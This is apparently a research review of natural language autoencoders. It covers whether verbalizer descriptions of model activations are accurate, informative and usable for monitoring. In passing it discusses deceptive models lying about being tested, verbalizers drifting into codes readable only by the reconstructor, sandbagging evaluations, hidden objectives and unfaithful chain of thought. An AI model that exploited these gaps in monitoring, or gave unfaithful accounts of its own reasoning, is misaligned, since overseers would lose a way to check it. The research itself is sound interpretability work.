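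The bound has limits even as a measure of information. Ent(*H*) is usually unknown, so one can't convert an FVE into bits, but one can still compare two sets of descriptions of the same activations. A lower error also doesn't prove that the descriptions improved, because the reconstructor may have become better at using the same texts. In that case, *q* moves closer to *p* and the bound rises, but the mutual information doesn't change.

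A larger problem is that texts can be informative without being true. A verbalizer could write "bus" for every train and "train" for every bus, and its reconstructor could undo the swap. The mutual information would stay the same, because any one-to-one renaming of the texts preserves it, but every statement about buses and trains would be false.

To conclude that a description is true as well as informative, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues must also assume that the models use words with roughly their usual meanings. Both models start as copies of a language model that already associates the word "train" with trains, and the warm start and the KL penalty keep the verbalizer close to ordinary English. Mentioning trains is therefore probably the easiest way to convey information about trains to the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also reason that a claim that doesn't reflect the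 activation should, in theory, contribute little to the reconstruction.

They concede that the loss guarantees none of this. They worried in particular that the verbalizer might drift into a code that only the reconstructor can decode, or that it might copy the input. A copied input would be accurate and would rebuild the activation well, but it would tell the reader nothing new. The verbalizer cannot copy the whole input in their setup, because descriptions stay under 500 tokens and the activations come from longer contexts, but some descriptions do quote whole sentences.

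They advise reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to a claim that recurs at several tokens, and corroborating it by independent methods before trusting it. Looking for repetition helps against errors that vary from token to token, but not if the verbalizer makes the same mistake everywhere, for instance because of a pattern it learned from Claude's warm-start guesses.

### Descriptions that nobody asked for

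Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer to a question. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The researchers doubt they would have thought of the right question to ask an activation oracle. If they had asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle could have produced a plausible answer from the question alone. One of their oracles, asked about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up and unrelated story about memorable brand names.

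The argument is about how often each tool would mention Russian when the model does not represent it. For example, suppose an oracle asked about Russian answers yes in 90% of the cases where the model represents it and 30% of the cases where it doesn't. A yes then multiplies the odds that the model represents Russian by 3. If a verbalizer mentions Russian in 40% of the cases where the model represents it and 1% of the cases where it doesn't, a mention multiplies those odds by 40.

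With the same figures, the odds that something is present fall to about a seventh of their earlier value when the oracle answers no, but only to about three fifths when the verbalizer does not mention it. An unprompted description can therefore be good evidence that something is present but poor evidence that it is absent.

The 1% matters a great deal, and it will differ between topics. For the language-switching cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked how often the descriptions mentioned other foreign languages and found that the rate stayed near zero. But the verbalizer also gets cues from its fixed prompt, which mentions an important investigation. Šekrst and Geld point out that this prompt, the warm-start texts or the KL penalty could each explain something it writes. A remark that the model suspects it is being tested might therefore have a much higher background rate than a remark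 about Russian.

Researchers could also ask the target model itself whether the preceding conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might work out the answer from the whole conversation only when asked, and that a deceptive model might lie. They speculate that a verbalizer is less able to draw new inferences because it receives a single activation, and that it may report honestly because training rewards it for encoding the activation fully. Šekrst and Geld reply that a full encoding identifies the state completely but need not describe what the state does.

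### Identifying a vector and describing it

An invented description of the activation at "train" in Maria's sentence might read: "The model is preparing to scold Maria, who has left her umbrella on the train for the third time." The sentence never says she has done this before, and we can suppose that the model is only preparing to output a full stop. But in a collection of a million activations, perhaps only one comes from a sentence with a Maria, an umbrella and a train, so anyone with the collection could pick out that activation from this description, and a good reconstructor could rebuild it.

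Šekrst and Geld divide descriptions into identifying and characterizing clauses. Their example describes a state as active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words identifies the state and may be enough for the reconstruction. The remark about softening bad news characterizes the state. It improves the score only if including it brings the reconstructed vector closer to the original, and it can do that whether or not it is correct. A false account, such as the model estimating the reader's social class, would score equally well if its wording moved the vector closer by the same amount.

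Two true descriptions can also differ in how well they explain. When a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first represents Texas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first gives a clue to how the model arrived at Texas. Šekrst and Geld imagine a reconstructor that recovers only Texas from either phrase, so both get the same score. Their point resembles Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and how it presents that referent.

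Chalnev had raised much the same difficulty in March 2026. The verbalizer only has to write something that puts the reconstructor into a similar internal state, and because the reconstructor is a finetuned copy of the target model, guessing the original text is an easy way to do that. Chalnev also worries that the verbalizer, given an activation from the middle of a calculation, might recover the problem and solve it itself. A correct answer in the description would then not show that the target model had reached one.

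*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* makes the argument in terms of games between a speaker and a listener. In training, the listener must rebuild the activation the speaker saw, whereas an overseer must tell a true description of it from a false one. Training does penalize ambiguity between activations, so the paper goes too far in claiming that training never requires a description to exclude other activations. If one description serves equally for two perpendicular vectors, the best guess lies halfway between them, with a cosine of 0.71 and a squared error of 0.59, and separate descriptions could bring the error to zero. Training also compares several descriptions of the same activation, but it ranks them by reconstruction error rather than truth.

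The paper gives −log μ as a useful measure of how specific a description is, where μ is the share of activations the description is true of. "The model is processing text" is true of all activations and scores 0, while a description true of one activation in a thousand scores about 10 bits. A good description has to be both true and specific. Reconstruction mostly encourages specificity, and a more specific description has more details that can be wrong.

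### Chain of thought, introspection and testimony

Šekrst and Geld see the same problem in chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. They cite experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, and the answer often stayed the same. In others, a biased hint in the prompt influenced the answer, but the reasoning never mentioned it. Training rewarded the model for the answer, and a correct answer doesn't require an accurate account of how the model reached it. NLA training rewards the reconstruction, which doesn't require such an account either.

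The comparison is inexact. A model reads its own chain of thought while answering, so the text can contribute to the answer, but the target model never reads a verbalizer's description. On the other hand, a chain of thought may reveal nothing about the process that produced the answer, while a description that allows a good reconstruction must carry some information about the activation.

Human introspection offers an older parallel. In one experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and on some trials the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Another study involved a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. The speaking hemisphere saw a chicken claw and the other saw a snow scene. The patient's left hand, guided by the hemisphere that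 had seen the snow, pointed to a shovel, and the patient said a shovel was needed to clean out the chicken shed.

The experimenters knew these explanations were wrong because they had a separate record of what each person had chosen or seen. No such record exists for what an activation means. Šekrst and Geld don't dismiss all self-reports, citing the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who distinguished reports of information a person is attending to from explanations that need further inference. They caution that this framework doesn't transfer directly to NLAs, but it suggests that "the model wants to comfort Maria" deserves more suspicion than "umbrella".

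Readers may not make that distinction. If a friend says that coriander tastes of soap to her, we believe her because people are generally reliable about how things taste to them. Šekrst and Geld think readers will trust a verbalizer in the same way, even though it has no comparable record of reliability. They hold that a machine's report counts as evidence about a state only if the state caused the report and the report is about that state. The round trip shows only that the state caused the report.

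Šekrst and Geld blame Anthropic's announcement for encouraging this trust, because its title describes the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text". They fear that a regulator might treat a description as testimony, or the lack of one as exoneration. The announcement warns that explanations can be wrong, and Šekrst and Geld cite enthusiastic news coverage but no regulator who has made either mistake. The second mistake would be worse, because the figures for Russian above show that a verbalizer's failure to mention something is weak evidence that it is absent.

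### How much the argument proves

Šekrst and Geld show that a false description can score as well as a true one, but this doesn't imply that trained verbalizers often write false descriptions. How often they do has to be measured, and the measured error rates are high for claims about the input.

If several wordings reconstruct equally well, the reward does not favor the true one, and the verbalizer's output depends largely on what it learned from the guesses in the warm start. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls such guesses "plausible" or "implausible" rather than "true" or "false", because nobody has the ground truth about the underlying computation. Its example of an implausible guess is that a baking recipe is about dogs, and the post cannot rule out even this as an account of what the model computes. Critics therefore have the same difficulty showing that a claim about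 processing is false as supporters have showing that it is true.

Identifying and characterizing also overlap more than Šekrst and Geld's examples suggest. If a model is writing a poem and the activation contains a plan to use "rabbit" as the next rhyme, then "the model plans to rhyme with 'rabbit'" describes what the state is for and also helps to rebuild it. Šekrst and Geld accept that characterizing words can affect the reconstruction, so their conclusion that the score is "completely insensitive" to the characterizing part goes further than their argument supports.

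The later layers receive nothing from this position and layer except the vector, so a perfect reconstruction would have the same effects on the model as the original. But someone would have to run the model to find out what those effects are. A description can produce a vector that preserves the state's role even if readers can't tell from the description what that role is.

Šekrst and Geld's most practical objection is to the advice to corroborate descriptions. Researchers have other tools for checking descriptions of ordinary behaviour, but for a hidden objective in a production model, the kind of case NLAs are for, they may have no independent truth to compare with. I think this is right about direct confirmation but too pessimistic about testing. Researchers who don't know a model's objective can still change its internal state and see whether its behaviour changes as the description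 implies, which Šekrst and Geld themselves recommend.

They also propose having tools print identifying and characterizing clauses in separate fields, and treating the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for the uncheckable ones. The separate fields seem sensible, but the minimum is harder to justify. As they admit, nothing guarantees that the two kinds of claim have similar error rates, and a verbalizer could in principle make more errors about names, which are checkable, than about plans.

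### Blaming the reward

Lek and colleagues start from the information bound and examine its probability model. The usual reward amounts to assuming that all activations fitting a description cluster around one direction. If they form several clusters, the bound is loose, and a description can carry information that earns the verbalizer no reward. In an extreme case, narrowing the possibilities to two opposite vectors does not reduce the best achievable error at all. Lek and colleagues still aim to make the activation probable given the text, but use a reconstructor that can represent several clusters.

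It isn't obvious why this should reduce false claims. Perhaps giving a verbalizer credit for a vague but correct statement reduces the incentive to invent a precise one. Lek and colleagues don't claim to have proved this. They say their reward may still favour unsupported wording, and that richer feedback doesn't guarantee that a description is supported by the source text or faithful to the model's mechanism. Their reward also would not detect the swap of "bus" and "train", nor would any other reward based only on how well the text predicts the activation.

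A more direct remedy would be to penalize claims that the source text doesn't support. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* argues that the standard reward never punishes an unfaithful claim because it depends only on whether the reconstructor can decode the claim. Lek and colleagues decided against using the source text because it would bias descriptions away from what the activation alone contains. If the activation at "train" encodes a guess that the text is a language exercise, a verbalizer trained with this penalty could learn to omit the guess, even though an NLA is meant to reveal such things.

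*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proposes an additional term that rewards descriptions for distinguishing true accounts from false ones. This term requires labels for which accounts are true. For claims about the input, a language model could write the false accounts by adding content that the text lacks. For claims about processing, nobody has the labels, and the round trip was originally attractive because it didn't need them.

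### Where the predictions differ

Not every prediction in the table is one its holders state outright. Some follow from their arguments.

| Question | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Šekrst and Geld | Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do false claims become rarer as reconstruction improves? | They should, if false claims help less than true ones | Not necessarily | Not necessarily under the usual reward |
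| Would a richer reconstruction reward help? | Compatible with their view | It might, but could not certify a description | It should reduce false claims while keeping descriptions useful |
| Does an edited description change the model as its words say? | It should, if the description captures what the model represents | Only a test can tell, and a good reconstruction doesn't settle it | No prediction |

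Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also need the words to keep their ordinary meaning, so a faithful paraphrase of a description should give nearly as good a reconstruction as the original. If it didn't, a reader couldn't rely on the English even when the FVE was high. Passing this test would not answer Šekrst and Geld, since the false descriptions they discuss are in ordinary English, or Chalnev, who expects some of the content to come from the verbalizer's own reasoning.

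## Whether descriptions grow more informative and more accurate with training

Informativeness is how well a reader who sees only the description can predict things about the source text or the model's behaviour. Accuracy is the share of the description's claims about the source text that are true. The description "A woman has left her umbrella on a bus" is wrong about the bus in Maria's sentence, but a reader can still learn from it that the text is about travel and that a woman has lost something.

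Joint training usually makes descriptions more informative, and much of the gain comes early. It has not reliably made them more accurate. On several open models, descriptions became less accurate as reconstruction improved.

### What a reader can predict

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues constructed inputs for which they knew at least one thing that an activation should encode. They used these inputs in five evaluations of NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at successive points in training. A grader model reads the descriptions and tries to recover the known fact.

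The tasks include classifying the source text, picking out its true continuation, and inferring traits of a user such as gender or occupation. Bazzani and Mossing also describe a task about hints, in which the target model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square next to one option. In some transcripts the square always marks the correct option, in others always an incorrect one, and the descriptions should reveal which. An evaluation called Safety Sandbagging is about an assistant's reasons for giving an answer, such as ethical concern about the request.

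Scores rose during training for all three models, though some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 NLA's classification accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, so most of it came from the warm start, and joint training removed only about a sixth of the remaining errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the missing information may be absent from the activation or hard to put into words, or that the evaluation may be noisy.

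The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but the best scores on four of the five tasks. This may only reflect differences between the target models. A language model that could read the whole input would probably also do well on all five tasks, so the scores don't show that NLAs reveal anything a reader of the text would miss. They are still useful for following progress within a training run.

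In a related experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues finetuned four training checkpoints of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer into activation oracles. All four did better than an oracle made directly from Opus 4.6. But more joint training did not always help, and the warm-started verbalizer sometimes made a better oracle than the later versions.

Lek and colleagues designed a more detailed evaluation for open models, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash serves as three judges. The utility judge receives the description and a question but not the source text. The source-support judge compares the description with the source text, and the writing judge receives only the description.

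The utility judge answers questions from 12 classification tasks, such as topic, sentiment, and grammatical tense, with 112 texts per task. It also picks the true next 32 tokens of a document from ten candidates and predicts whether the target model answered a user, refused, or asked for clarification.

A judge could answer many of these questions from the topic alone. To test for more specific information, Lek and colleagues formed 658 pairs of similar texts and wrote a question for each pair that the two texts answer differently. Their illustration is "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", with the question "Who lent the book?" The judge answers once with the description of the right text and once with the description of its partner, which they call a hard negative. The score is

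separation = log [ *p*(correct answer | right description) / *p*(correct answer | partner's description) ]

If the judge gives "Alice" a probability of 0.8 after the right description and 0.2 after the other, the separation is log 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If both descriptions mention only that somebody lent a book, the separation is zero.

After the warm start, the separation was roughly 0.6 to 1.1 nats, depending on the target model. Within the first few hundred updates it rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 nats, so the ratio inside the logarithm rose from about 2 or 3 to between about 3 and 11. The descriptions had therefore come to carry information that distinguishes a text from its near neighbours.

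Most of this separation comes from the partner's description misleading the judge. Relative to having no description, which leaves the judge at chance, the benefit from the right description grew from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49, while the harm from the partner's description grew from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86. Part of the imbalance is arithmetic, because with two options the right description can at most double the probability of the correct answer, a gain of 0.69 nats, while the harm has no upper limit. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the benefit is 0.47 nats and the harm is 0.92.

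A benefit of 0.31 to 0.49 nats raises the judge's probability from 0.5 to a typical value between about 0.68 and 0.82. So even after training, a reader of the description is often still unsure who lent the book.

Longer training can also make descriptions less informative about some things. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 runs on Qwen3-8B, three for each of four versions of the recipe, over 500 iterations. Every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100 iterations. For most of training, descriptions kept getting better at revealing a secret word that the target model had learned to conceal, and at naming concepts that the researchers had injected into its activations. After the early gains, they stopped getting better at indicating the age of a blog's author. They got worse at mentioning a plausible method for solving a maths problem, and at indicating the date of a prose passage written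 between 1700 and 1920, even though reconstruction was still improving.

Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations contain little about an author's age, since even Claude Opus 4.8 is worse at inferring age than period from a text. The maths method and the period may be in the activation but help little in rebuilding it. With limited tokens, the verbalizer would then learn to omit them in favour of details that reduce the error more. Training for the highest FVE could therefore produce a description that lacks the information a researcher wanted.

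### How many of the claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined accuracy most closely in the Opus 4.6 NLA. They used Haiku 4.5 to split the descriptions into checkable claims about the input, judge whether each was true, and rate how specific it was. For a passage about Korean court history, a thematic claim is that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty. A claim about an entity might be that the text mentions a man named Jungjong, and a claim about a detail might be that it contains a particular quotation.

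Michael Zhang and Alex Turner later studied how much NLAs depend on their warm start. They give the published share of true claims as 64% for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details. The false claims were usually close to correct. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention.

Across the three Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason to expect it to fall, because true claims helped reconstruction more than false ones. Writing quality declined steadily over training.

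On open models, Lek and colleagues found that error rates were high and trended upward. Their source-support judge marks each claim in a description as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and must quote the source for the first two verdicts. It leaves out predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation. Assertion risk is the share of the remaining claims that are contradicted or unsupported. The table gives their results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released. Its last column gives the share of each description's tokens that belong to contradicted or unsupported claims.

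| Target model | Classification | Picking the continuation | Assertion risk | Tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

A judge using the Qwen NLA's descriptions classified texts correctly 79% of the time, although about 93% of the claims in them failed the check. An example from the same target model shows how. The source text introduces a musician, Jonn Hart, and gives his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives it as Kristopher Ellis, then as two other names. All three are wrong, but a reader would still learn that the text is about a person and gives his real name. The incompatible names also count as a writing defect.

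Lek and colleagues then trained their own NLAs with the standard reward on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. Assertion risk rose with the FVE and was 78% to 84% at the best checkpoints. They also report correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 between the FVE and their confabulation index. Their alternative reward, Flow-NLA, largely prevented the increase in assertion risk.

Those correlations are less informative about false claims than they look. The index averages assertion risk and the number of writing defects, each relative to its value after the warm start. Writing defects rose by 0.71 to 1.00 per description, to around 1.5, so they roughly doubled or more. Assertion risk started at around 70% or higher and rose by at most 11 percentage points. Worse writing therefore accounts for most of the rise in the index. Also, any two quantities that both rise during training will be strongly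 correlated, whether or not one causes the other.

### Telling true claims from false ones

A high error rate would matter less if readers could tell which claims to discount. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated a claim made at the final token. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

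This supports the advice to look for repetition, but it may partly be an effect of specificity. Themes persist from token to token and are also the claims most often true, so repetition may mainly pick out themes. Testing whether repetition makes a specific detail such as "bus" more believable would require comparing details only with other details. Neighbouring activations also share much of their content, so ten descriptions of them are far weaker evidence than ten independent descriptions would be.

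The reconstructor might provide another way to check accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error increased. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both differences were noisy in individual texts, so they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims.

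Deleting a claim tests whether it helps the reconstructor at all. If "left her umbrella on a bus" is deleted, the reconstructor loses the umbrella and the idea of transport along with the mistake. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* uses a narrower test. It reverses one claim at a time and counts the claim as grounded if the reversal lowers the reconstruction score (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) by more than a set threshold.

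On the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, although the descriptions scored 0.84 as a whole. At thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10, the shares were 4.2% and 1.6%. These figures are minimums because reconstruction isn't very sensitive: in a test with topics known to be in the activation, it detected them only 28% of the time. If specific claims were equally hard to detect, the true share would still be only about 7%.

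The edits can also distort such tests. One model that wrote the altered descriptions changed the intended claim and nothing else in 68.4% of cases. Most of its bad edits also rewrote surrounding text, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. The published results use another model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time. Deleting claims carries a similar risk, because deleting a true claim may remove more of the surrounding information than deleting a false one.

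A grounded claim can also be false, so its truth needs a separate check against the text.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a comparable weakness. The reconstructor favored the verbalizer's description over an alternative containing one false claim in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, about one and a half standard errors above chance. It favored the verbalizer's description over descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But the paper treats the verbalizer's description as true. Since these descriptions usually contain false claims, some of the 35 comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would pull the result towards 50%.

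Generating more descriptions and picking a good one helps only a little. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a judge with access to the truth chose the best of five samples, matched for specificity, and the share of false claims fell from 74.7% to 68.8%. If most samples contain the same kinds of mistakes, even perfect selection can't remove many of them.

The same paper shows one way these mistakes arise, using small models trained on stories generated from a template, so that descriptions can be checked without a judge. Each story names a person, a place and an object before the point where the researchers read the activation, and an activity and an ending after it. The activation cannot contain the last two items, because the model has not reached them, yet the verbalizer confidently filled in all five. It got the activity and the ending right no more often than chance. Even for items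 that a simple classifier could always recover from the activation, its answers were correct between 44% and 96% of the time, depending on the run. A verbalizer that has learned to include a name or a place in every description will do so whether or not the activation contains it.

### What survives from the warm start

Zhang and Turner tested how much a verbalizer's descriptions depend on the warm start by changing the texts it imitates during that stage. They ran Anthropic's released code on Qwen2.5-7B with 20,000 documents, a fifth of the usual number. Their ordinary run reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75 with the larger set.

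In their simplest test, they added the same sentence to every warm-start text, a version of Cato the Elder's demand that Carthage be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with that sentence. Joint training removed it from all of them within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so a sentence that was the same for every activation took up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another.

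A fixed sentence at the end is easy to drop, so Zhang and Turner next asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the explanations. One warm-start text compared the momentum of an unfinished list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 iterations, 9% of the verbalizer's descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200, 0.6% did. At the end of training, 2 of 1,000 mentioned it, one of them in the name Carthage College, and neither expressed affection for the city. Here too, the comparisons used tokens that could have carried information about the activation.

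The last experiment used deliberately false warm-start texts. Zhang and Turner told Claude to find the features a model would use to predict the next words, and then write related nonsense in their place. Given an advertisement for a workshop in Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. It did not follow the instruction perfectly, and almost always quoted the final words of the passage correctly.

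Claude Opus 4.8 judged the trained verbalizers' claims on 1,000 new texts. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text.

| Warm-start texts | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Claude's deliberately false guesses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

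After joint training, the verbalizer with the false start rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary one, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training had closed nearly all of the gap between the two in reconstruction but very little of the gap in plausibility. The ordinary verbalizer's share of plausible claims also fell by almost two thirds during training.

In the experiments with Carthage, training removed material that did not help reconstruction, which supports part of Anthropic's argument. False claims survived because they contained information useful for reconstruction. For example, a description that wrongly calls an article about exercise a book still gives the reconstructor the correct topic, and it may also quote the last word correctly.

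The published percentages are hard to interpret because they seem to count only claims judged fully true. Some are as low as 0.7%, even though the judge could give partial credit and was told to be lenient, and even the descriptions from the false start usually contained a correct final word. If so, many of the "implausible" claims may be partly right. That would change the absolute figures more than the comparison between the two runs, which had the same judge.

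### Why the measured trends disagree

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed flat, and they infer that joint training probably doesn't directly encourage them. Lek and colleagues saw false claims increase on three open models, and Zhang and Turner saw plausible claims fall sharply on one of those models. Bazzani and Mossing report that all their evaluations, including claim accuracy, improved over the first 100 iterations, so Qwen3-8B may show a different pattern.

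The most obvious difference is the target model. Claude Opus 4.6 is far more capable than Qwen2.5-7B, and the verbalizer made from it is presumably far more capable too. Among the released NLAs, the two with the largest target models have the lowest assertion risk. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B have almost the same risk despite their different sizes. The source of the warm-start texts also differed. Claude wrote them for Anthropic and for Zhang and Turner, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote them for Lek and colleagues.

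The judges also use different criteria. Lek and colleagues penalize any assertion about the source that the text does not state or imply, so a correct guess about where a passage was published would count as confabulation. Zhang and Turner's judge skipped claims it could not check but scored nonsensical ones as zero. Because the writing gets worse during training, part of the fall from 21% to 7.6% may come from claims becoming garbled. Anthropic's judge, Haiku 4.5, sometimes put claims in the wrong category.

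Measurements of two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B show how much such choices can matter. Lek and colleagues measured an assertion risk of 92.6% on Anthropic's released NLA and 83.7% on their own, even though they used the same judge for both and the classification scores were similar. The nine-point difference between these NLAs, which were trained in nearly the same way, is about as large as the increase during training that Lek and colleagues want to explain.

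The error rate could rise as descriptions become more specific, even if no type of claim became less reliable. In Anthropic's figures, 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details are true. If those rates stayed fixed, a description with equal numbers of both would have 44% true claims. If training changed the mix to three details for every theme, the share would fall to 34%. The hard-negative results suggest that descriptions do become more specific, so some of the increase in false claims may come from a shift toward details. A fair comparison would count the true and false claims per description at each level of specificity.

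Running one evaluation on all the NLAs could settle the disagreement. Researchers would take checkpoints from each training run, including Anthropic's, generate descriptions of the same texts, and have the same judges score them all, with people checking a sample. They would also need new runs on several sizes of one model family, with identical warm-start texts and length limits. If the trend still differed by model size, scale would be the likely cause. If the difference disappeared under a common judge, the disagreement would mostly be due to how the descriptions were measured.

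On the first question in the table of predictions, existing results show fairly clearly that better reconstruction does not by itself make false claims rarer over a full training run. The rate of false claims stayed flat on Claude and rose on open models, which is a reason not to rely on more training to fix the problem.

### Claims about the text and claims about the computation

All these error rates compare descriptions with the source text, which can differ from the activation in either direction.

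A description that is false about the text may still be true of the model's state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance, and attribution graphs, which estimate how much internal features contribute to an output, supported this account. If a description of the state at the tool's output had given the result as 491, a source-support judge would have marked it as contradicted, even though the model might have represented 491 there.

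Conversely, a true statement about the text may have nothing to do with the activation. A verbalizer that recognizes a sentence about a lost umbrella could correctly guess "train" even if the activation kept only the idea of a vehicle. This would raise its accuracy without making it better at reading the model's activations.

Some checks test descriptions more directly against the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared descriptions with the SAE features active at the same point and found generally strong agreement. However, features tend to represent broad concepts, so this comparison can more easily confirm that an activation concerns travel than that it concerns a train.

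Bazzani and Mossing test whether descriptions reveal a fact about the model's behaviour that the text never states. Qwen3-8B sees 30 questions with a black square next to the correct option, followed by one with the square next to a wrong option. When it answers the last question incorrectly, the researchers remove the square and ask again. The square caused the mistake if the model now answers correctly, but not if it repeats the same wrong answer. A judge then tries to determine which case occurred, using the description at the last square. On this test, the descriptions stopped improving after about 100 iterations, and none of the changes to the recipe helped. The activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the square.

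A stronger experiment would use two versions of a model that reach the same answers through different steps. Researchers could train both to calculate (3 + 4) × 5, one by adding first, which gives 7 as an intermediate value, and the other by multiplying first, which gives 15 and 20. They could confirm which steps each version uses by changing an intermediate value and checking the answer. For example, replacing 7 with 8 in the first version should change its answer from 35 to 40.

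Both versions would read the same problem, so checking a claim against the text would give the same result for both. A verbalizer that reads the computation should mention 7 for one version and 15 or 20 for the other. If it mentions 7 for both, it is probably working out the sum itself. Repeating this test and the usual text check throughout training would show whether accuracy about the text and accuracy about the computation change together. Until someone does this, the measured error rates are good evidence about how verbalizers describe texts but much weaker evidence about how they describe computations.

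## Whether a different reward reduces false claims

More training on reconstruction error doesn't make descriptions more accurate, so several groups have tried changing the reward. Lek and colleagues still reward recovery of the activation but measure it differently. With their measure, false claims stay close to their level after the warm start. Other researchers check descriptions against the source text, which addresses false claims more directly but may teach the verbalizer to leave out anything the text doesn't contain.

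### What a single prediction leaves unrewarded

The usual reconstructor returns one vector per description, which Lek and colleagues call point reconstruction. If the activation *H* and the prediction *u* both have length 1, the squared error is

‖*H* − *u*‖² = 2 − 2 *u·H*

Many different activations could lead to the same description *z*. Averaged over them, the error is 2 − 2 *u·μ*, where *μ* = E[*H* | *z*] is their mean. The reconstructor does best when *u* points the same way as *μ*, which makes *u·μ* equal to the length of *μ*:

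min E[‖*H* − *u*‖² | *z*] = 2 − 2‖*μ*‖

So the best achievable loss depends only on the mean of the activations that fit the description. Adding information that leaves this mean unchanged doesn't increase the verbalizer's reward, even with a perfect reconstructor. Letting the reconstructor predict vectors of any length wouldn't change this, because the best loss would then be 1 − ‖*μ*‖², which also depends only on the mean.

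Two descriptions can carry the same amount of information but earn different rewards. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). Without a description, the mean is (0, 0) and the loss is 2. "It is horizontal" and "It points right or up" each rule out half of the directions, so each carries one bit of information. The first earns no reward because right and left still average to (0, 0), which leaves the loss at 2. The second earns a reward because it moves the mean to (0.5, 0.5) and lowers the loss to 0.59.

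The result changes if the reconstructor also sees a noisy copy of the activation,

*x* = *aH* + *bε*

where *ε* is random Gaussian noise. Let *a*² = *b*² = 0.5, and suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy is (0.6, 0.6). The best estimate is an average of the four directions, weighted by how likely each is to have produced *x*. These weights are proportional to exp(*a x·H* / *b*²), which gives right and up 42% each and left and down 8% each. The estimate is about (0.35, 0.35), with a squared error of 0.55. If the reconstructor also reads "it is horizontal", it can exclude up and down. Right then gets 85% and left 15%, the estimate becomes (0.69, 0), and the error falls to 0.10.

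The same description can increase the error when the noise is unlucky. If the noisy copy had been (−0.6, 0.6), the description would have made left look more likely and raised the error from 1.93 to 2.86. Such noisy copies are less common when the true direction is right, so the description reduces the error on average.

Real activations can't be as extreme as this example once an NLA reconstructs them well. An average cosine of 0.8 means a loss of 0.4, so by the formula above the average length of *μ* must be at least 0.8. If half of the activations that fit a typical description pointed one way and half the opposite way, *μ* would have length 0. Information about how the activations spread around their mean can still go unrewarded. The example shows that this can happen, but not how much it matters in practice.

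### How Flow-NLA works

Lek and colleagues built Flow-NLA to reward this kind of information. They keep the verbalizer, its warm start, GRPO and the KL penalty, but they replace the reconstructor with one that removes noise from an activation with the help of the description. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes a group of descriptions of an activation *h*, as before.
2. The researchers rescale the coordinates of *h* in a fixed way to get *x*, then mix it with Gaussian noise to form *xₜ* = *ax* + *bε*, where *a*² + *b*² = 1.
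3. The reconstructor receives *xₜ*, the noise level and a description *z*. It predicts a combination of noise and signal, *v* = *aε* − *bx*, known as the velocity, and learns from its squared error.
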